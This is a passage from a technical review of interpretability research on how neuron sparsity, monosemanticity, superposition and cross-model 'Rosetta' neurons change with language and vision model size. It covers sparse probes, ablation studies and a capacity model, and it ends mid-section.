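| Qwen 2.5 (3B and 7B) | SiLU | 0% |

GELU is another smooth function, so early dead neurons do not require ReLU. Unlike the other models, OPT and Phi-2 lack gating, the second set of reading weights that Llama-style models use. This may matter more than the choice of function. The threshold for counting a neuron as dead is also harder to meet with SiLU. A steady input of −2 gives −0.05 with GELU, which counts as dead, and −0.24 with SiLU, which doesn't. Some of the gap in the table may therefore come from the definition of a dead neuron.

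The evidence on size is mixed. In *Sparsing Law*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2024) measured how many neurons they could skip on each token before perplexity rose by 1%. They trained models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters with similar width-to-depth ratios, and estimated the share of active neurons each would approach with unlimited data. From the smallest model to the largest, this share rose by 1.7 percentage points with ReLU and fell by 2.7 with SiLU. A 2.4B ReLU model settled at 6.48%, close to the smaller ones. These results conflict with the finding that living neurons fire less often in larger OPT models, although both could hold if the effect appears mainly above a few billion parameters.

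Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, studied larger models, including Gemma 3 from 1 to 27 billion parameters. They measured the largest share of activations they could set to zero, starting with the smallest, while keeping 99% of the model's accuracy. This share tended to rise with size in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, so larger models without ReLU also seem to need a smaller share of their neurons at any one time. The neurons that aren't needed for one token are not necessarily dead, because they may matter for another.

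Neurons can also die for reasons unrelated to a shortage of concepts. When Cetin and colleagues added a penalty on activations to their ReLU model, over 30% of the neurons died, mostly early in training. Partly resetting the dead neurons' reading weights after every training step revived almost all of them and raised average task accuracy from 46.2% to 46.6%. The small gain suggests that the revived neurons added little to accuracy, although the model could evidently keep them in use.

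The training algorithm can have a similar effect. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) studied models trained with Muon, a recent method for updating weights. Muon can give some neurons in an MLP layer much smaller updates than others. These neurons learn slowly and then receive even less training signal, until some contribute almost nothing. In the openly released models they inspected, dead neurons were concentrated in the early layers, as in OPT. They count a neuron as dead when its training signal stays weak and its updates stay small, so their counts are not comparable with those for OPT.

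OPT is older than Muon, so Muon cannot have caused its dead neurons. But the Muon result shows that dead neurons in early layers are not enough to establish that those layers had run out of concepts. Dewulf and colleagues prevented neurons from dying by evening out the updates, and their method's advantage over Muon grew as they widened the MLP layers. If the extra neurons had been useless, keeping them active should not have helped more in wider layers. The token detectors are therefore better evidence for the concepts-to-neurons explanation than the dead neurons are.

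The OPT detectors suppress the tokens that trigger them, but detectors in newer models may not. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compared the directions that neurons read and write in 12 gated models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Neurons in the early-middle layers mostly reinforced what they detected, while those towards the end of the network tended to reduce it. The comparison covered all neurons, not just token detectors, so early detectors in these models could still suppress their triggers, but they would be exceptions to the general pattern.

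## Pythia models: how many neurons it takes to represent a feature

The search for token detectors in OPT could only find neurons that respond to a handful of words. Gurnee and colleagues instead chose over 100 features in advance, such as "this text is in French" and "this person is an athlete", and looked for the smallest group of neurons that reveals each one. They studied seven Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI, ranging from 12,288 MLP neurons (70M parameters) to 524,288 (6.9B). On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per feature, but individual features differed widely.

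### Sparse probes

A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that can use the activations of at most $k$ neurons. It predicts that the feature is present when

$$\sum_{i \in S} w_i a_i + b > 0, \qquad |S| \le k$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $S$ is the chosen set of neurons, and the probe learns $w_i$ and $b$ from labelled examples. With $k = 1$, the probe is a threshold on one neuron's activation. If it does as well as a probe with $k = 100$, a single neuron carries nearly all the information about the feature that a linear classifier can use. If performance keeps improving as $k$ grows, the information is spread over many neurons.

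Choosing $S$ is hard because one layer of the smallest Pythia model has 2,048 neurons, which makes about 1.4 billion possible groups of three. To compare model sizes, Gurnee and colleagues used a shortcut. They kept the 1,024 neurons in a layer whose average activation differed most between examples with and without the feature. They trained a probe on these neurons, then repeatedly dropped the ones with the smallest weights and retrained the probe on the rest, which gave results for $k$ from 256 down to 1.

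Plain accuracy is a poor score for a rare feature, because a probe that always answers "no" is usually right. The researchers instead used F1, which combines two other measures. Precision is the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

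Suppose a test set has 1,000 tokens, of which 100 are French. The counts below are invented.

| Neuron fires on | French tokens | Other tokens | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most French text | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| French nouns only | 30 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Any Romance language | 100 | 200 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The noun neuron and the Romance neuron have similar F1 scores, but the noun neuron is too narrow and the Romance neuron is too broad. Low precision with high recall can also mean that a neuron is polysemantic, since a neuron that fired on French and on 200 tokens of Python would get the same scores as the Romance neuron.

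Averaged over features and models, one well-chosen neuron reached an F1 of 0.83, and eight reached about 0.9. One random neuron reached 0.57 and eight reached 0.76, so almost any neuron contains a little information about most features. For choosing a single neuron, ranking neurons by the difference in their average activation between examples with and without the feature worked as well as a much slower search for the best one.

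### Three patterns with size

For each feature and model, Gurnee and colleagues trained probes on every layer and reported the best layer's score on new examples. Programming languages and facts about people, such as their occupation, tended to need fewer neurons in larger models. For some of these features, no single neuron worked well as a detector in the small models, but one did in a larger model. The number of neurons needed for parts of speech and compound words hardly changed with model size. For some of the simplest properties of text, such as capital letters, the smallest models seemed to need the fewest neurons.

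Larger models may do better partly because there are more neurons to choose from. With 43 times as many candidates, the best match for a feature should be somewhat better even if the larger model represents features in the same way as the smaller one. Testing on new examples doesn't remove this advantage.

Gurnee and colleagues offered two mechanisms for the patterns. One comes from *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which proposed that a network's knowledge consists of separate chunks, learned in order of how often they are useful, and that larger models learn more of them. Every Pythia model would then learn parts of speech, but only the larger ones would develop a neuron for a particular occupation. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts how a model's error falls with more parameters but usually underestimates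 how fast the error falls during training.

The other mechanism is neuron splitting, in which several specialised neurons in a larger model replace one general neuron in a smaller one. For example, separate neurons for individual hexadecimal characters may replace a neuron for hexadecimal text. Similarly, a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large model has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting in online posts. If each of these covers a third of the cases, the best single neuron has a recall of 0.33 and an F1 of at most 0.5. The feature then appears more spread out when probed, although each neuron may have a clearer meaning than before.

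Together, these mechanisms can account for a feature needing fewer neurons, more neurons or the same number, so the curves alone can't confirm them. Gurnee and colleagues suggested a better test of splitting, but left it for future work: predicting a general neuron's activation from the summed activations of a few specialised neurons.

A feature can also need several neurons because it combines simpler features. The team found separate neurons for different sports, which a probe for "athlete" would have to combine. Researchers can distinguish this from superposition by checking which neurons fire together. Only one of the sport neurons fires for a given athlete, whereas neurons that share a feature in superposition fire together. This check fails for a feature such as "living female footballer", because a model could represent it with three neurons, one for each property, that also fire together.

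Some features were not represented by any small set of neurons. A probe for telling true statements from false ones kept improving until it used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90% accuracy. The researchers suspected that even this probe was detecting endings that the model assigned low probability, rather than falsehood.

### "Social security" and misleading top examples

Compound words gave the clearest evidence of superposition. "Social security" is two tokens, which together mean something different from either word alone, so a model has to recognise the pair. Gurnee and colleagues probed for 21 such pairs, for each one comparing texts that ended in both words with texts that ended in only one. They found many single neurons that separated the two kinds of text almost perfectly.

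On much more text, the same neurons also fired on a wide variety of unrelated phrases. No single neuron was enough to identify "social security", but the summed activations of three neurons in the same layer separated it almost perfectly from everything else in the text. The activations below are invented to show how this works.

| Text | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
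| social security | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Unrelated phrase 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Unrelated phrase 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| social media | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

A later layer that responds only to sums above 5 would detect only "social security", even though neurons A and B respond more strongly to other phrases. This arrangement suits pairs of words because only one pair can end at any given token, so two of these features never occur at once. Zeroing neuron A would erase the model's response to phrase 1. It would also lower the sum for "social security" to 4, which is too low for the later layer to detect.

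Neurons could also be polysemantic without superposition if the model represented features along axes tilted relative to the neurons. To check this, the researchers compared the 50 best neurons in a layer with the 50 best random combinations of neurons. The single neurons were better at detecting compound words, so the neuron axes matter. The rest of the case for superposition is that models recognise far more phrases and names than they have neurons.

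The team also warned against judging a neuron by the texts that activate it most. One neuron in the 70M model fires on "prime factors" and many other phrases. But in a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 examples that activated it most were German words starting with "Schönhe". Anyone who saw only those examples would take it for a detector of one German word. Many studies of vision units rely on the same kind of evidence.

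A high F1 can also be misleading. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet fewer than half of its activations were on titles. The rest were on section headings, which are so rare in random text that the probe's negative examples contained hardly any.

### The French neuron

Some neurons, mostly in the middle layers, did seem to have a single meaning. They respond to the context a token appears in, such as its language, and fire throughout the text. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for French, for US patent documents and for code written in Go. Such neurons may help the model interpret ambiguous tokens. For example, many programming languages use the word "return", but the Go neuron fires on it only in Go code.

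The team avoided claiming that the French neuron is truly monosemantic, because it also fires on French names in texts in other languages and might respond to something too rare to appear in their samples.

Setting a French neuron to zero on all tokens tests how much it matters to the model's loss, the prediction error that training minimises. In the 70M model, this ablation raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and left other languages nearly unaffected. In the 6.9B model, ablating a French neuron raised the loss on French by only 0.2%. If the loss started at 3 in both models, perplexity would rise from 20.1 to 25.5 in the 70M model and to 20.2 in the 6.9B model, so even the small model kept most of its ability to predict French text.

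The effect shrank 40-fold while the number of neurons grew 43-fold. One neuron is 0.008% of the small model and 0.0002% of the large one, so the damage was roughly proportional to the share of neurons removed. The close match may be a coincidence, because the 0.2% is rounded and the true drop could be anywhere from 30-fold to nearly 60-fold. Each model also has its own French neuron, so the comparison is between the best neurons the probe happened to find.

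### What this means for removing a concept

Removing the best neuron for a concept from a large model will probably do little. In the 6.9B model, researchers would have to remove about 40 neurons as strong as its French neuron to match the damage from removing one in the 70M model, assuming the effects add up. Those 40 are only 0.008% of the larger model's neurons, so French could take up as small a share of the neurons there as in the 70M model. To test this, researchers would have to ablate groups of French neurons of increasing size and compare each with an equally large random group.

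Such groups may be large. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) counts 269 French-specific neurons in Llama-3.1 at its strictest threshold and 1,786 at its loosest. These neurons respond to French, but many may not matter much for predicting it.

*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) showed that a neuron can respond to a feature without mattering much to the model's predictions. The researchers studied the 70M Pythia model at many points during training and found 229 neurons that, at some point, could tell German from English with an F1 of at least 0.85. Most lost this ability soon afterwards, and ablating most of them had no noticeable effect on the loss. The exception was a neuron in layer 3. Fixing it at its average value for English text raised the trained model's loss on German by over 10%.

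That neuron makes common German tokens more likely, and it also activates later neurons that complete common German sequences and stay inactive without it. Removing a neuron like this can therefore do more damage than you would predict from its output vector alone.

Other parts of a model can also limit the damage. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) in models of several families and sizes. Later components partly compensated, though unevenly, and sometimes overcorrected. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar compensation after the removal of whole attention layers. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), much of this apparent repair occurs because some components already oppose each other in the intact model, so removing one leaves the other with less to counteract.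 On either account, a small rise in loss doesn't prove that a component was doing little. All three studies concern attention, so they don't establish how much of this happens when a French neuron is removed.

The effect of ablation doesn't always shrink as models get larger, either. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) covers much smaller models (0.4 to 57 million parameters). Ablating neurons associated with the agent of a sentence, the person or thing that acts, hurt the smaller of these models but improved the larger ones. Neurons associated with time mattered at every size. The French result therefore doesn't reliably predict how ablation will work for other concepts.

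### Does scale work against monosemanticity?

In *Learning from Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2024) interpreted the French result differently. They repeated the ablation on Pythia models with 70 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters and again found smaller effects in the larger models. They took this as a hint that larger models rely less on monosemantic neurons, and proposed that the decline of such neurons is a key reason larger models perform better.

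The ablation results are weak evidence for this. In all three models, removing the neuron mainly hurt French, so the neuron in the largest model was still specific to French but less important. Redundancy would explain this if other neurons carried the same information, and so would splitting if French nouns and French verbs had their own neurons. In both cases, the larger model could have more monosemantic neurons for French than the small one.

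The German neuron also shows that the effect of ablation is a poor measure of monosemanticity. Early in training, the neuron already distinguished German from English with an F1 of 0.9, but ablating it soon afterwards raised the loss by only 0.4%. The effect later grew to over 10% as the rest of the model learned to use the neuron. Judged by ablation, the neuron would have seemed far less monosemantic early on, even though it already identified German well.

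Wang and colleagues also tested their idea by discouraging monosemantic neurons during training. They scored each neuron by how far its activation $z$ was from its average $\bar z$, relative to its usual variance $S^2$:

$$\phi = \frac{(z - \bar z)^2}{S^2}$$

A neuron with an average of 1 and a variance of 4 gets a score of 9 when its activation is 7. For the highest-scoring neuron, they passed its average to the rest of the network in place of its activation and reversed the sign of its training signal. Without the reversal, training would push the neuron's activation back up and make it more extreme.

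The gains were small. BERT, a language model from 2018, improved from 79.6 to 80.2 on a set of language tasks, or to 80.5 with tuned settings. A small image classifier's accuracy rose from 80.9% to 81.1%, while the largest of the three that Wang and colleagues tested stayed at 85.1% without tuning. A simpler variant without the reversal also raised BERT's score, to 79.8, although they argue that this variant makes neurons more monosemantic.

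Their score also doesn't measure whether a neuron has one meaning, because a neuron that fires strongly on two unrelated rare features can score as highly as one that fires on just one. The method may help simply because it stops the network from relying too much on any one extreme activation.

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) replied in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* that monosemanticity has no consistent relationship with model size. Gurnee and colleagues had proposed large input weights combined with a strongly negative bias (a constant added before the nonlinearity) as an indirect sign of superposition, and Yan, Xiang and colleagues used the same measure. In an idealised model, this combination becomes more extreme as more features share the same dimensions. By this measure, the 410M Pythia model was more monosemantic than the 6.9B one, but the 1B model was less monosemantic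 than the 1.4B one. The two larger GPT-2 models were more monosemantic than a smaller one.

Yan and colleagues argued that monosemanticity should be encouraged, because it increased when they trained models to prefer better answers over worse ones. This evidence is also indirect. Llama models have no biases, so for those models they measured how much activations differed between inputs, which can increase without any neuron coming closer to having a single meaning. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, describes whether to encourage or inhibit monosemanticity as unsettled.

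A model's reliance on French neurons could also fall because it handles more of its languages with shared neurons. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) reports that the ratio of shared to language-specific neurons rose over three generations of Qwen models, all with about 7 billion parameters, so size can't explain the change.

The split that Dravid and colleagues found in vision models also appears in language models. As language models grow, their recurring neurons become more selective but make up a smaller share of all neurons. Larger models could therefore have more monosemantic neurons and still be less monosemantic on average.

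## Neurons that recur across models: how their number grows with size

Sparse probes can only test features that researchers have thought of and labelled, but comparing separately trained models removes that limit. When a neuron in one model has a close counterpart in another, the pattern they both respond to probably comes from the data rather than an accident of training. Dravid and colleagues call these Rosetta neurons. They counted them in language models with up to about 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion, and found that their number rises with model size, but more slowly than the total number of neurons.

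### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Dravid and three co-authors introduced the term in *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), after the Rosetta Stone, which carries the same text in three scripts. They compared eight vision models, including classifiers and image generators, and typically found around 50 shared concepts, such as parts of objects, outlines and colours.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for shared neurons in five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. For each neuron in one model, they searched each of the other models for the neuron whose activations correlated with it most over 100 million tokens. (A correlation of 1 means that the two activations rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means no linear relationship.) From this correlation they subtracted the best correlation with random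 mixtures of the other model's neurons, to check that individual neurons matched better than arbitrary mixtures. They counted a neuron as universal if the difference, averaged over the other four models, was above 0.5. For example, a neuron that averaged 0.8 for its best match and 0.2 for its best random mixture would qualify.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium, about 1.3%, recurred across models. Most of these had a clear meaning. The most common kind responds to one word or part of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters have their own neuron. Others respond to a comma in the previous token, to a position in the text, or to places in Canada. Universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally fire strongly, as you would expect from detectors of a single feature.

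In GPT-2 small, 4.16% of neurons were universal, or about 1,530, so the smaller model had both a higher share and a higher number of them. But only 1.26% were universal in Pythia-160M, which has as many neurons as GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues therefore left open whether universal neurons become rarer with size.

### Keeping only mutual best matches

Dravid and colleagues compared many more model sizes and matched models from different families, such as Pythia and OPT. They ran both models in each pair on the same set of about 10 million tokens from the Pile and correlated every neuron in one with every neuron in the other.

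Different models split text into different tokens, so the researchers first had to line up the activations. They kept only the token boundaries that both models share and averaged each neuron's activation over the tokens between those boundaries. For example, one model might split "weather patterns" into "wea", "ther" and " patterns", and the other into "weather", " pat" and "terns". The only shared boundary inside the phrase comes after "weather", so each neuron gets one value for "weather" and one for " patterns".

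A pair of neurons counts as a match only if each is the other's best match. The correlations below are invented.

| | Neuron B1 | Neuron B2 | Neuron B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A1 | **0.9** | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Neuron A2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Neuron A3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | **0.7** |

A1 and B1 match, and so do A3 and B3. A2 correlates most with B3, but B3 correlates more with A3, so A2 has no match. If A2 and A3 are near-duplicates, the rule counts only one of them. GPT-2 has many near-duplicates, including 105 universal neurons that respond to the marker at the start of a text. The rule also sets no minimum correlation, so a pair can match at 0.4 if neither neuron has a better partner. The counts are therefore not comparable with the number of universal neurons in GPT-2.

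Each pair of vision models included an image generator. The researchers generated 50,000 images, recorded the generator's activations, and ran the images through the other model. To check whether generated images distort the matching, they compared two ordinary vision models on both real and generated images. The generated images gave about 93% as many matches as the real ones, and most of the matched neuron pairs were the same.

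### More Rosetta neurons, but a smaller share

The number of Rosetta neurons $R$ followed a power law in the number of neurons $N$:

$$R = c\,N^{\alpha}$$

The constant $c$ depends on the model families, and $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for every combination of families, in both text and images. Ten times as many neurons therefore give between $10^{0.5} \approx 3.2$ and $10^{0.7} \approx 5$ times as many Rosetta neurons, and their share of all neurons falls to between a third and a half of what it was. The language models ranged from about 40 thousand to 2 million neurons. Over this 50-fold range, the law gives 7 to 15 times as many Rosetta neurons.

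In Pythia-160M, 2,672 of the 36,864 neurons (7%) were Rosetta neurons. If $\alpha$ were 0.6, a model with 2 million neurons would have about 29,000 Rosetta neurons (1.5%).

The power-law fits have an $R^2$ (the share of variation that the fit explains) of around 0.99, but each curve has only three to six points, and a straight line often fits three rising points well. The agreement between families is better evidence than the fit of any one curve. The exponent also stayed in a narrow range below 1 when Dravid and colleagues relaxed the matching rule, required matches across three families, or compared Pythia models that had seen equal numbers of tokens.

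A larger model offers more candidates for matching, which could raise the count even if the models had nothing in common. Two tests rule this out as the main explanation. In the first, the researchers matched untrained networks and found few pairs and no steady increase with size. In the second, they matched trained networks but shuffled the activations of one, so they were comparing its response to one piece of text with the other's response to a different piece. Each neuron kept the same set of activation values, but the number of matches fell to roughly 20 to 100 and no longer grew with size.

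The one family that did not follow the law was DINOv3, a recent series of vision models. Its number of Rosetta neurons did not rise steadily with size, although the number in the earlier DINOv2 series did. DINOv3's training includes a constraint that keeps some internal representations similar to those from earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suspect that this constraint changes how features are arranged among neurons. If so, the law depends on the training method as well as on size.

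### Why the count might grow as a power below one

Dravid and colleagues explain the law with a simple mathematical model of superposition, in which a network has a limited capacity for keeping features separate and gives the most important features the most. They rank features by importance and assume that the importance of the feature at rank $r$ is

$$w_r = C\,r^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta > 1$$

With $\beta = 2$, the tenth feature is a hundredth as important as the first. Each feature also has an isolation score $s_r$. To calculate it, take the neuron most dominated by the feature and divide the variance in its activation that comes from the feature by the variance from everything else. A score of 3 means that the feature accounts for three quarters of the variance. The network then maximises

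$$\sum_r w_r \log(1+s_r) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm expresses diminishing returns, since raising $s$ from 0 to 1 is worth as much as raising it from 1 to 3 or from 3 to 7. It comes from treating a neuron as a noisy reading of its feature. The budget grows with $N$ because the model limits the total variance of the activations in proportion to the number of neurons.

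The solution takes four steps:

1. At the optimum, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that has any. Otherwise, moving some from one feature to another would help. This gives $w_r/(1+s_r) = \lambda$, with the same $\lambda$ for all of these features.
2. Let $r_0$ be the rank at which isolation reaches zero. There, $\lambda = C r_0^{-\beta}$, so $s_r = (r_0/r)^\beta - 1$ for features above the cut-off and 0 for the rest.
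3. Adding up the scores must use the whole budget. Treating rank as continuous and integrating the scores from rank 1 to $r_0$ gives
$$\kappa N = \frac{r_0^\beta - \beta r_0}{\beta - 1} + 1$$
For large networks the term $r_0^\beta$ dominates, so $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$.
4. Suppose a feature produces a Rosetta neuron when its score is at least some fixed $\tau$ greater than 1. The last such feature has rank $r_0(1+\tau)^{-1/\beta}$, so the number of Rosetta neurons also grows as $N^{1/\beta}$.

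With $\beta = 2$ and $\tau = 3$, two networks with cut-offs at ranks 10 and 20 would look like this:

| | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Score of feature 1 | 99 | 399 |
| Score of feature 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Score of feature 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Score of feature 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of all scores | 145 | 618 |
| Features scoring at least 3 | 5 | 10 |

The larger network needs 4.3 times as many neurons to double the number of clean features. Many of the extra neurons make already clean features cleaner.

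### What the derivation depends on

The result rests on several assumptions, and changing any of them can change the growth law.

| Assumption | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|
| Importance falls as a power of rank, with $\beta > 1$ | If importance falls exponentially, the count grows only with the logarithm of $N$. If $\beta < 1$, it grows in proportion to $N$. |
| Features outnumber neurons at every size | The count levels off once every feature has a clean neuron. |
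| Isolation is worth $\log(1+s)$ | If it is worth $s/(1+s)$, the exponent becomes $2/\beta$ for $\beta > 2$, and 1 for smaller $\beta$. |
| The budget is proportional to $N$ | If it grows as $N^\gamma$, the exponent becomes $\gamma/\beta$ for $\beta > 1$. |
| Training finds the best allocation | The count also depends on the training method. |
| Two networks rank features alike but mix minor features differently | If they rank features differently, fewer neurons match. If they mix minor features in the same way, polysemantic neurons match too. |

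The observed exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to a $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2. They are consistent with the capacity model but do not test it, because the model can produce any exponent below 1 and Dravid and colleagues did not measure $\beta$ separately. Estimating $\beta$ from the data would allow a test, but the predicted exponent would depend on the function assumed for the value of isolation. An exponent of 0.6 implies a $\beta$ of 1.7 with the logarithm but 3.3 with $s/(1+s)$.

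The assumption that features outnumber neurons may be wrong for some layers. Voita and colleagues suggested that OPT's early layers have dead neurons because they have more neurons than patterns to represent. A dead neuron's activation never changes, so it cannot match a neuron in another model. A growing number of dead neurons would therefore lower the share of Rosetta neurons even without superposition. But this can't explain the whole trend, because the share also falls in comparisons that don't include OPT.

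Dravid and colleagues also simulated pairs of networks with up to 131,072 neurons and recovered the predicted exponents for six values of $\beta$ from 1.5 to 3. They built the predicted isolation scores into the simulated neurons, so the simulation confirms that their matching method can detect such a pattern but doesn't test whether training produces one.

### Adding neurons to a toy network

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) studied how width affects a network small enough for them to know every feature. In their main task, the network must recover 512 features from an input that compresses them into 64 numbers. About eight features are active in each example. The network has one layer of neurons between input and output, and the researchers could change the width of this layer without changing the task.

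They presented one feature at a time and divided each neuron's strongest activation by the sum of its activations over all the features. A neuron that responds to only one feature scores 1, and one that responds equally to two features scores 0.5. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if it scored above 0.999.

Wider layers had more monosemantic neurons. When a network had somewhat more neurons than features, every feature could have at least one neuron of its own. In one network with 1,024 neurons, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had neurons that were nearly monosemantic. Even these networks still had about 64 highly polysemantic neurons, the same as the number of inputs. Each fired for a large share of the features, and together they mainly adjusted how confident the network's output was.

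This agrees with the finding that larger models have more Rosetta neurons. But the toy task has only 512 features, so a layer can become wide enough to give each feature its own neuron. The capacity model assumes that the number of features keeps up with the number of neurons, so this never happens.

Results from the toy networks also cast doubt on the assumption that training finds one best allocation. Networks of the same width reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons, depending on the learning rate (the step size of each training update). Starting the neurons with negative biases, so that only strong inputs activate them, made highly monosemantic networks much more likely. Isolating features in single neurons therefore brought no measurable benefit on this task. But in a second task, where the network had to output the absolute difference between two sets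 of features, more monosemantic networks reached a lower loss, as the capacity model suggests.

### Recurring neurons become more selective

The capacity model also predicts that recurring neurons become more selective as models grow, while other neurons become less selective. In the model, the average isolation of Rosetta features increases as $N^{(\beta-1)/\beta}$, which is the square root of $N$ when $\beta = 2$. The average isolation of features that remain in superposition falls as $N$ grows.

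Researchers can't measure isolation directly in real models, because nobody has a full list of the models' features. For language models, Dravid and colleagues instead compared each neuron's output vector with the direction for every token in the vocabulary. A selective neuron should align strongly with a few tokens and hardly at all with the rest. They measured this with excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a bell curve and rises when a few values lie far from the average. If 20 tokens out of 50,000 lay ten standard deviations from the average and the rest followed a bell curve, excess kurtosis would be about 3.5. Among Rosetta neurons in Pythia, OPT and Qwen 2.5, average excess kurtosis rose with model size, while for other neurons it stayed close to 0.

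For vision models, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated a neuron most, with maps of where in each image it fired, and asked whether a single visual feature explained all of them. In OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and the image generators, the share of "yes" answers rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and fell for the others. To check GPT-5.4's judgments, they gave it ten new images and asked it to pick the five that strongly activate a neuron. It was right about 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The other five images came from the bottom half of the neuron's activation ranking, so this test, like the human experiment with extreme images, provides little evidence about weaker responses.

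Part of the rise could be a selection effect. If the mutual-match rule favours selective neurons, the average selectivity of Rosetta neurons would rise as their share of a model falls from 7% to 2%, even if neurons in larger models were no more selective overall. But the remaining neurons should then also become slightly more selective, because they would include some that would have counted as Rosetta neurons in a smaller model. In the vision models, the remaining neurons became less selective, so selection alone can't explain the split between the two groups.

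This may be why people found randomly chosen units no clearer in larger vision models. Most units are not Rosetta neurons, and Rosetta neurons make up an even smaller share of the units in a larger model.

### From general text to code and mathematics

If larger models isolate features further down the ranking, their Rosetta neurons should include more detectors of rare and specialised patterns. Dravid and colleagues collected the 20 passages that most activate each Rosetta neuron and noted the type of document each came from. They then divided each document type's share of these passages by its share of the text. Code makes up 12% of the tokens, so if 24% of the passages were code, the ratio would be 2.

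As Pythia and Qwen models got larger, the ratios rose for code and mathematics, and in Pythia they fell for general prose and conversation. Random samples of 1,000 other neurons showed no such shift. All the Pythia models were trained on the same text, so the larger ones had not been trained on more code. Some of the new neurons are very specific, and one in Pythia-6.9B could pick out JavaScript functions almost perfectly.

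The "mathematics" category contains only one source, a collection of computer-generated exercises that makes up about 3% of the tokens. Scientific papers, including mathematical ones, belong to another category. The result therefore shows more neurons for a very uniform kind of text, which may be easier to isolate than mathematical reasoning in general.

### Removing the recurring neurons

Dravid and colleagues ablated all 2,672 Rosetta neurons in Pythia-160M. For comparison, they ablated five random samples of other neurons, each matching the Rosetta set's neuron count in every layer. Ablating the Rosetta neurons raised perplexity much more.

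Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, also found that universal neurons matter more than others. In five GPT-2 small models partway through training, zeroing the roughly 5% of neurons that were universal changed the models' predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others reportedly changed them very little. If so, the models could do without about 95% of their MLP neurons, which is hard to reconcile with other ablation results. The size of the effect is therefore doubtful, although its direction agrees with the result for Pythia.

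The damage in GPT-2 was also far greater when Nandan and colleagues removed universal neurons from the first layer than from any later one. Neurons for single words are concentrated in the first two layers, so much of the effect may come from losing basic information about the current word. The comparison in Pythia controls for depth, because its random samples match the Rosetta set layer by layer, but it doesn't control for the strength of the neurons. Universal neurons in GPT-2 tend to have large weights, and removing a neuron with a large output vector would do more damage whether or not it had a single clear meaning.

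Both experiments used small models. Rosetta neurons make up a smaller share of the neurons in larger models, and ablating a single French neuron did far less damage in Pythia-6.9B than in the 70M model. It is unknown whether Rosetta neurons as a group remain as important at 30 billion parameters.

### What matching single neurons misses

Matching detects a shared feature only if both models represent it in a single neuron. Two models might each recognise "social security" through the combined activity of three neurons, without any neuron in one closely resembling a neuron in the other. Neuron splitting can also hide a shared feature. If one model has separate neurons for capital letters in abbreviations and in shouting, and another has separate neurons for capitals in headings and in code, these neurons may not match even though both models detect capitals. Larger models may share more features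 that are spread over several neurons, so the falling share of Rosetta neurons doesn't mean that they have less in common.

A neuron without a match can also have a single clear meaning, for instance if the other model never learned the same feature. Whether a neuron has one meaning can depend on how broadly you define a feature. In an example from Dravid and colleagues, a neuron that responds to cats and dogs is monosemantic if the feature is "mammal" and polysemantic if the features are species.

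The kurtosis measure can also miss neurons that do something other than promote particular words. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium that makes the model less certain but leaves the ranking of the words mostly the same. It increases the overall size of the residual stream, and the rescaling step before the output then shrinks the differences between the words' scores. Comparing this neuron's output vector with individual words would not reveal that role, however specialised the neuron is.

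## Training data: what more tokens and a different mixture change

Larger models usually train on more data, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Cetin and colleagues trained a 0.5B model on 10 billion tokens and a 2B model on 40 billion, both with a penalty on activations. The average number of neurons active on a token fell from 39 per layer in the 0.5B model to 24 in the 2B model. Parameters and tokens both quadrupled, so either or both could explain the drop. The vision comparison between ImageNet and LAION had a similar problem, because the training task changed along with the amount of data.

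### Comparing sizes at equal numbers of tokens

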